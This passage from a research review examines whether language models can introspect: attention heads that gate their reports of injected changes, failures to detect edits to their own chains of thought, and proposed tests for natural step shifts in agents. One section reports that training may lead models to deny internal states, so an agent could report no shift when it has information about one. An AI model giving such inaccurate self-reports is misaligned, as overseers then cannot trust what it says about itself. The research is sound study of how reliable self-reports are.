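### A causal route from state to report

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* provides the best evidence that a report can depend on an internal change without cues from the text. The researchers studied attention heads, which carry information between tokens. In each model, they found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named.

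They tested these roles by copying the heads' outputs from one run into another. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still carried the location of a change. In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with a change at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with a change at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

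The text was identical in all these runs, and the researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so the change could not have influenced the answer through anything the model had written. This satisfies grounding and internality for injected changes. The researchers also argue that the gate heads provide indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, because information about the location did not automatically produce a report.

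This finding is compatible with Ferrara's. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses the layers, strengths and concepts that worked best to study how reporting works when it succeeds. Ferrara tested whether models reported a range of alterations not chosen for being easy to notice. The main test altered layer 16, which is past the middle of some of the models. Ferrara also tried layers 8 to 31 with three of the models and still found no usable signal in their yes-or-no answers.

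Training affects whether models report what they detect. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, base models, which have not been trained as assistants, could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But assistant training also seems to suppress reports. When the researchers removed from Gemma 3 27B the internal direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, training may lead an agent to report no shift even when it has information about one.

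### When the change is in the text

Models also have trouble noticing changes to their own written reasoning, even though they can read it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, gave four large open models their own earlier reasoning, with half of the examples edited. Even when warned of possible edits, the models usually did only slightly better than chance at detecting them. On two of the three question sets, most results were not clearly above chance even when the researchers deleted the entire second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models were at chance.

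The models detected edits to other models' reasoning about as well as edits to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting odd reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of how they reason.

In a separate test, the researchers told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked which step it affected. The models found a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time. They found an inserted step unrelated to the problem between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, depending on the model.

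A model that receives edited reasoning computes new hidden states from the edited text. It has none left from writing the original, so it can only judge whether the text seems like something it would write. This result therefore doesn't show that the models lack access to past hidden states. An agent in the middle of a run, by contrast, may still have its earlier states available.

The results suggest that an agent could find a step boundary by rereading its transcript if the step begins with an obvious change of subject. Such a change resembles the irrelevant insertion, which models often found. Rereading would probably not help much if the agent changed its approach without leaving a clear mark in the text.

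### Would natural shifts be easier or harder to report?

Lindsey acknowledges that concept injection creates a situation that never occurs in training, and that it may misrepresent what models can do in ordinary use. It could overstate or understate their abilities.

Natural shifts may be harder for a model to report than injected ones because they are less unusual. Injected vectors are often several times as long as a normal hidden state and are unrelated to the text. Lindsey considers it possible that models detect them through a general mechanism that responds when a state doesn't fit its context. But when an agent finishes one checklist item and starts the next, its new hidden states fit the context because the model computed them from it, so this mechanism would not respond.

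On the other hand, training doesn't directly reward models for recognising injected vectors, but it may reward them for keeping track of their own work. A model that represents which stage of a task it has reached can better predict what comes next. The replaced-word experiment suggests that some models do use earlier internal states to check whether an output was intended. Natural shifts also tend to leave clues in the text, which make a boundary easier to report but make it harder to show that the report is introspective.

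Experiments with random changes show that it is risky to generalise from one kind of shift to another. The models tested by Fornasiere and colleagues located random noise very well, but in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, models named the right position in less than 7% of trials when the researchers replaced concept vectors with random ones of the same relative size. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, while the other researchers changed one word at one layer and allowed the answer "none". Any of these differences might explain the gap.

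A fairer test would use shifts from agents' own work. Researchers could average the change in hidden states across many points where an agent switched approaches, much as Leckie and colleagues found a direction for switching categories in lists of animals. They could then add this vector, at its natural size, to a turn where the text shows no new step, and ask the agent where its latest step began.

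If the agent failed to detect such shifts, fine-tuning might help. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of concepts that were not in the training data, with no false alarms. However, its ability to detect other kinds of vector depended closely on how similar their direction was to the one used in training. An agent trained to detect injected concepts might therefore still miss the shifts between its own steps.
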